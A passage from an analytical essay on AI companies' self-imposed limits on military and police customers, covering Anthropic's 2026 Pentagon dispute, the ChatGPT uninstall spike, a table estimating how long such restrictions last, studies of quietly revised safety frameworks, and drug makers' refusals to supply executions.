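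Investors do not seem to have been deterred. Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised $81.34 billion, the most ever, at a price above the range it had advertised. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus had warned that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. The prospectus also said customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that customers were leaving.

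### The boycott of ChatGPT

OpenAI gained the work that Anthropic lost, under a deal also worth up to $200 million, and some OpenAI customers objected. On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. From then until 3 March, uninstalls averaged about three times the daily rate of the previous 30 days, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower (2026).

Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reported from the same firm's data that new US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday and a further 5% on the Sunday. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, making Claude the most downloaded app in the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Claude had never overtaken ChatGPT in US phone downloads before.

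These percentages probably overstate the size of the boycott. Few people delete an app on a normal day, so even four times the usual number can be a small share of its users. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. The percentages also cover only the first few days. Later losses would be hard to attribute to the Pentagon deal because ChatGPT was already losing market share to Gemini and other rivals before the dispute, as Nolan (2026) reported on 5 February in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*.

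Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, read the surge in Claude's popularity as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may align. They may be right about that week, but many people who download a chatbot never pay for it, and Anthropic competes mainly for corporate customers. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. The boycott may have affected the contract more than OpenAI's revenue, since Altman amended the surveillance terms while it was going on.

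### What Google gave up and won back

Google's refusals after 2018 cost it very little. Its share of Maven was $15 million over 18 months, when its parent company earned more than $130 billion a year. The largest contract it passed up was JEDI, worth up to $10 billion, which it might not have won anyway. Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon. In December 2022, while its pledge on weapons was still in force, Google won a place on the replacement, a contract worth up to $9 billion that it shares with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

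The $1.3 billion ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract is perhaps a better guide to what Google missed. But Google might never have built the same system, and even that sum, spread over several years, would be a tiny part of its income. Nolan reports that the protests also made Google wary of defence projects in general, and nobody can say how much the bids it never made would have earned.

Since 2025, Google has won an award worth up to $200 million and a deal of undisclosed value to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. In December 2025, Gemini also became the first model on the Pentagon-wide platform GenAI.mil. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so these contracts can hardly have been decisive for its finances either. Google probably cares more about its standing with the government and its share of a growing market than about the immediate income.

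### The government returns for Mythos

The government's renewed interest in Anthropic suggests that competitors could not fully replace it. On 17 April 2026, seven weeks after Trump's order to federal agencies, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's products weeks earlier.

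Judge Lin's temporary order had lifted the general ban by then, so civilian agencies were free to return. Anthropic also made returning easy by briefing senior officials before the release and committing resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. Still, the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos so soon after the Pentagon's designation suggests that the agency thought no other model was good enough for some work.

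The Pentagon's leaders did not change their position. In June, Hegseth wrote that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". In early September, Michael said the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Anthropic therefore gained meetings and users with a better model, but the Pentagon still did not accept the two bans. It is not publicly known what limits apply to the agencies that use Mythos.

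Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government also remained poor. In June, it sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. The cloud analyst David Linthicum, asked by Fortune about the company's prospects, said, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". Anthropic's critics in government may have had other reasons for the export control, but the company has made enemies there and can't count on them to give it the benefit of the doubt.

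### When refusing can pay

A refusal is most likely to be worthwhile when the customer has no equally good alternative. Mythos is the clearest case, and Claude was in a similar position in early 2026, when it was the only leading model on classified networks. This advantage is temporary because competitors improve their models, and a customer that has just had trouble with one supplier will pay to avoid depending on it again. Storage is at the other extreme. Microsoft could withhold it from Unit 8200 on principle, but could not expect the unit to have much trouble replacing it.

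Consumer trust can help a company that refuses if the public hears about the refusal and can easily switch to its product. Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite choices on the same day, and consumers could switch between them in a minute on their phones. Most refusals are less visible. When Google's deal committee turned down the credit-scoring project, the financial firm knew, but Google could not have gained customers from the decision until the press reported it months later.

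Any help a refusal gives in recruiting and keeping staff is harder to measure than a lost contract but could be worth more. In 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At that price, keeping two such researchers is worth as much as the ceiling of a Pentagon award. However, few people are known to have resigned over the 2026 deals, and a refusal can also put off researchers who want to do military work.

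Refusing a customer is expensive when that customer provides much of the company's income or can influence its other customers. The Pentagon provided little of Anthropic's revenue, but Hegseth tried to turn every defence contractor against the company, which could have cost it billions. Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers were outside the defence industry and it could pay for two lawsuits. It forecast losing at least half of its business with defence contractors. A start-up that sold mainly to those contractors might not have been able to afford such a loss, even if it held the same convictions.

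## How long self-imposed restrictions have lasted

A company that can afford to refuse a customer this year may accept that customer next year. Anyone who relies on a restriction, such as an employee who joined because of it, needs some idea of how long such restrictions usually last.

The table below covers eleven of the best-known restrictions since 2018. "Weakened" means the company deleted the restriction, made an exception to it or started doing what it had ruled out. "Still standing" means only that no weakening was publicly known in early December 2026. Commercial pressure includes the wish to sell to a government. State pressure means a government used, or threatened to use, powers that an ordinary customer doesn't have.

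| Restriction | Adopted | Who could loosen it | Pressure met | Weakened | Months so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for "weapons" or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | June 2018 | Google | Commercial: defence market, competition in AI | February 2025 | 80 |
| Axon: no face recognition on police body cameras | June 2019 | Axon | Commercial: police customers | December 2025 | 78 |
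| IBM: no "general purpose" face recognition | June 2020 | IBM | Commercial: government contracts | Still standing, disputed | 78 |
| Amazon: no police use of Rekognition | June 2020 | Amazon | Little known | Still standing, in narrower wording | 78 |
| Microsoft: no face recognition "by or for" US police departments | June 2020 | Microsoft | Little: it had no such customers | Still standing | 78 |
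| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" | February 2023 or later | OpenAI | Commercial: Pentagon projects | January 2024 | 11 |
| Meta: no "military, warfare" use of Llama | July 2023 | Meta | Commercial: US defence work, the reputation of open models | November 2024 | 16 |
| Anthropic: no weapons use by any customer | September 2023 | Anthropic | Commercial: government customers | June 2024 | 9 |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare by the Pentagon | March 2025 | Anthropic | State: threats, then a designation. Commercial: a lost contract | Still standing | 21 |
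| Anthropic: no companies majority-owned from China and other unsupported regions | September 2025 | Anthropic | Commercial: lost revenue | Still standing | 15 |
| OpenAI: no deliberate surveillance of Americans by the Pentagon | March 2026 | OpenAI and the Pentagon together | None publicly known since the signing | Still standing | 9 |

Several entries are debatable. A copy of OpenAI's policy from February 2023 bans "activity that has high risk of physical harm" without mentioning the military, so the start date of the explicit ban is uncertain. In 2023, IBM agreed to build a biometric system with face matching for the British government, and said this was consistent with its promise. Axon's entry depends on how one counts a trial in Edmonton, Canada. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that police there were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the company described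 as early research and not a product launch.

A ban can also weaken before the company changes its wording. In 2023, while OpenAI still banned military use, it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

### Counting the restrictions that have not ended

The five restrictions that companies have weakened lasted a total of 194 months, or 39 months on average. This average probably understates how long a typical restriction lasts, because it leaves out the six still in place, three of which are already twice that old.

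Averaging all eleven restrictions gives 43 months, which is also too low. OpenAI's clause on surveillance is counted as lasting nine months because it has existed that long so far, but it might last another ten years.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finishes and some patients are still alive. One simple solution is to divide the total time all patients were observed by the number of deaths. The six restrictions still standing have lasted 279 months so far, which brings the total to 194 + 279 = 473 months. Companies weakened five restrictions in that time, or one for every 95 months. On this estimate, the average restriction lasts almost eight years, more than twice the first estimate.

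The eight-year estimate is not a forecast, because the method assumes that a restriction is equally likely to be weakened in any month. Three of the five were weakened within 16 months, and the other two lasted more than six years. Reclassifying one case would also change the estimate substantially. If IBM broke its promise when it took the British contract in August 2023, there were six weakenings in 433 months, and the estimate drops to six years.

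The larger problem is that these eleven restrictions are in the table because reporters wrote about them, and reporters mostly write about a restriction when a company announces it under pressure or abandons it. Restrictions that companies keep for years without incident get little attention, so the table makes failures look more common than they are.

The bias can also make restrictions look longer-lasting than they are, because outsiders may never notice when a company drops a little-known rule. Google's deal committee barred all projects involving creditworthiness in October 2020, and the public learned of it only because Reuters investigated. Google might since have lifted the bar, or might still apply it. Well-known restrictions have also probably faced more pressure than obscure ones, because they often became well known through that pressure.

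The table is useful for comparing explanations, but not for estimating the share of restrictions that fail. A fairer sample would include every restriction in force on a given date, with each one tracked from then on. Klyman's list of what 30 developers prohibited in April 2024 would be a good starting point.

### What happens to safety promises

Researchers have tracked another kind of promise, the safety framework, much more systematically. A safety framework sets out how a company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Twelve developers published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these documents and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions sentence by sentence.

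Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who a commitment applied to, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu made 710 entries, each following one commitment from one version to the next or recording a new one. Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

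That three-quarters figure leaves out commitments that stayed the same. The earlier versions contained roughly 540 commitments in total. By the next version, developers had weakened, removed or moved about 43% of them, strengthened 14% and left the other 43% materially unchanged. They also added 173 new commitments.

Even 43% probably overstates how much a typical revision weakens. Five of the twelve developers had published only one version, so the comparison excluded their commitments, all of which had survived so far. Zhu also left out most of the revisions that Anthropic had published with a marked-up text showing every edit. The one such revision that Zhu traced in full made only five material changes to a document with 61 commitments.

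Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn what had changed. Of 392 material changes in revisions that came with an account, 252 (64%) failed a strict version of this test. For about half of those, the account gave no hint of the change, and for the rest it mentioned the topic but not the particular change or its direction. Weakened commitments failed the strict test more often than strengthened ones (70% versus 52%). xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

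The weakest part of the study is the reliability of its coding. Claude models did the first round and the later checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less closely on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% is less reliable than the 75%.

Companies may not do what they promised, even if the wording stays the same. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on evidence each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13% and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies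 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. Nobody else could measure conduct either, because the White House had set up no way to monitor compliance.

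### What carries over to refusing customers

Both studies concern safety promises, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, and neither looked at refusals to sell, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to the cases in the table. Developers have legitimate reasons to rewrite a safety framework as they learn more about the risks and about which tests work. That kind of learning doesn't make a ban on police customers obsolete, but the ban does face pressure from customers who want to buy, which most safety commitments don't.

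Zhu's finding about quiet revisions is more likely to apply, because companies write and edit both kinds of document themselves. In February 2025, Google announced its new AI Principles near the end of a blog post about its annual responsibility report. The post, *Responsible AI*, lists three new "core tenets" but does not mention weapons or that Google had deleted its list of excluded applications.

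Two entries in OpenAI's changelog also fit Zhu's pattern, in which developers announce new limits more readily than loosened ones. OpenAI called the version without the military ban "clearer", but in October 2026 it announced its approval requirements for national security and police work. However, OpenAI had already introduced an approval rule for national security work by October 2025, and that month's entry mentions only "a universal set of policies", so some of the omissions may just be poor record-keeping.

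Regulators give safety frameworks some protection, but no comparable rule makes a company explain why it has started selling to an army. California requires large developers to justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a changelog. Neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu found that the share of changes made silently was no lower in revisions completed after California's law took effect in January 2026 (67%) than before it (60%). This compares only five revisions with three.

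### A promise can end before the conduct does

The lifespan of a written promise can be misleading, as Anthropic's safety framework shows. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors were doing. It removed that promise in 2026, in version 3.0 of the framework. Zhu notes that Anthropic explained this change at length but did not identify 27 other material changes in the same revision, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

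On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay came in the same year that Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back models.

Google likewise withdrew from the drone-swarm contest a year after it deleted its weapons pledge. In both cases, the company dropped its rule and later did roughly what the rule would have required, but it was no longer committed to doing so again. Next time, Amodei could decide that six weeks is too long, and he would not be breaking a promise.

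This is a loss, but a smaller one than you would assume from the date a promise ended. The opposite case is worse for outsiders because they may go on trusting a promise that a company no longer keeps.

### Did competitors' behaviour end the restrictions?

Competition is a common explanation for why companies weaken their promises. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that voluntary commitments tend to erode because rivals can undercut a company that spends more on safety.

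Some developers' safety frameworks let them consider what competitors have released. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind can consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already create. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

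The dates in the table only partly fit this explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their military restrictions within 13 months, and Google, the last to do so, cited global competition. But OpenAI loosened its restrictions first, so it was not following the others. All four may have responded to the same opportunity, as language models became useful to armies and the Pentagon started buying them. Fortune (2024) noted that news of OpenAI's software projects for the Pentagon came a week after the company removed its ban.

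Other restrictions have lasted even though competitors took the business. Specialist firms kept selling face recognition to American police after Microsoft and Amazon stopped. Anthropic kept its two bans after eight companies had accepted the Pentagon's wording. Competitors' willingness to sell makes a restriction more expensive, but a company can still choose to keep it.

### Commercial pressure and state pressure

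All five restrictions that fell did so under commercial pressure, and there is no public evidence that a government threatened any of the companies involved. Anthropic's pair of bans for the Pentagon is the only restriction in the table that faced open government coercion, and it is still in place.

Coercion might work on other AI companies even though Anthropic resisted it. A government doesn't need to threaten a company that gives way to the prospect of a contract, so it mainly threatens those that have already proved stubborn. Anthropic was the most stubborn supplier the Pentagon had, so its resistance is weak evidence of how others would respond.

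The table also can't show whether the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic discouraged other companies from adopting restrictions. A restriction that was never adopted, such as a clause that Google didn't insist on, has no start date and so can't be included in the table.

The two kinds of pressure are also hard to separate in Google's earlier decision. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the company removed its pledge a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Google may have wanted to please a new administration that could hurt it in other ways, for example through antitrust cases. But it had been selling to the Pentagon for years and had ordinary business reasons to want more of that work, so the table lists the pressure as commercial.

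Governments can also help a restriction last. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies matched US policy. Microsoft tied its limit on police use of face recognition to a future national law. Congress has not passed one, so Microsoft can't easily claim that the condition for lifting the limit has been met.

### Wording and the power to amend

Google's 2018 pledge lasted longer than any other restriction in the table that has since ended, even though it had the kind of vague wording that critics of voluntary promises often blame. OpenAI's plainly worded ban on "military and warfare" lasted about a year. Kelleher (2018), *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, appeared the day Google published its principles. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not specified how the company would be held to them.

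Vague wording probably helps a promise last, because it prevents little and makes a company hard to catch breaking the promise, so the company has little reason to delete it. Google kept its pledge unchanged and still won a place on the Pentagon cloud contract that replaced JEDI, because it could argue that general cloud services are not weapons. OpenAI's ban left less room for interpretation, so the company had to remove it before it could comfortably discuss military projects. Stelling and colleagues found similar vagueness in safety frameworks, where developers say that they "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate".

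Specific restrictions can also last. Microsoft's limit on police use has lasted six and a half years, though it covers only one technology, one class of customer and one country. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had general bans that covered every army in the world, or every weapons-related use, and weakened all three within 16 months. Most of the restrictions that have lasted rule out something small enough for the company to do without.

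Self-imposed restrictions are easy to change, but that does not seem to explain why only some have lasted. Google could edit the web page that contained its pledge, where it had reserved a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time." IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could also have reversed their positions on face recognition without anyone's permission, yet those limits have lasted.

OpenAI's surveillance clause is the only restriction in the table that takes two parties to change, and the second party is the Pentagon, the customer that the clause restricts. The contract stops the Pentagon from removing the clause alone, but it does little to stop OpenAI from giving it up, because the Pentagon would presumably agree. To prevent that, someone who wants the restriction to survive, such as a regulator, an independent board or a union, would need a say in changing it.

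Nobody in the table had given an outsider that power (Axon's ethics board, for example, could only advise), so the cases can't show how much it would help.

### Drug makers and executions

Pharmaceutical companies' refusal to supply governments has lasted longer than any AI company's. Most American states that carry out executions use lethal injection, with drugs developed for anaesthesia and other medical care. These drugs are dual-use in much the same sense as an AI model, since the same drug can sedate a surgical patient or help kill a prisoner.

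In January 2011, Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it. The company had planned to make the drug in Italy, but the authorities there wanted a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions, and Hospira decided it couldn't give one.

States switched to pentobarbital for executions. In July 2011, its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, began supplying the drug through a single specialty pharmacy. Lundbeck reviewed orders, turned down prisons in states that carried out executions, and made buyers sign a promise not to resell. In 2016, Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, placed similar controls on seven drugs. It sold them only through selected distributors that agreed not to supply prisons for executions, and it required government buyers to certify that the drugs were for patient care.

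The controls have not always worked. Some states bought execution drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep their suppliers secret. In 2018, a Nevada judge blocked an execution after the drug maker Alvogen complained that the state had obtained its product by deception. A month later, a federal judge let Nebraska carry out an execution despite objections from another manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi. Alabama began using nitrogen gas for executions in 2024.

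Still, no major manufacturer is known to have returned to selling openly for executions. One obvious reason is that a state that executes a few prisoners a year buys very little of a cheap drug that hospitals buy constantly. Pfizer gives up almost no revenue by refusing, and would risk its reputation with doctors and patients by selling. Microsoft was in a similar position on police face recognition in 2020, but an AI company that expects defence to become a large part of its business is in a very different one.

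The law also supported drug makers that refused to supply executions. Britain restricted exports of sodium thiopental for executions in 2010, and in December 2011 the European Union began requiring authorisation to export certain other anaesthetics that could be used in them. A European manufacturer that changed its mind would have had to persuade a government as well as its own board. In contrast, a government has penalised Anthropic for keeping a restriction.

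Whether a restriction holds also depends on the product. A prison that has used up its drugs or let them expire has to buy more, so a manufacturer that discovers a leak can close it before the next order. An army that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them without going back to the company. The closest an AI company can come to the manufacturer's control is to run the model on its own servers or withhold the next version.
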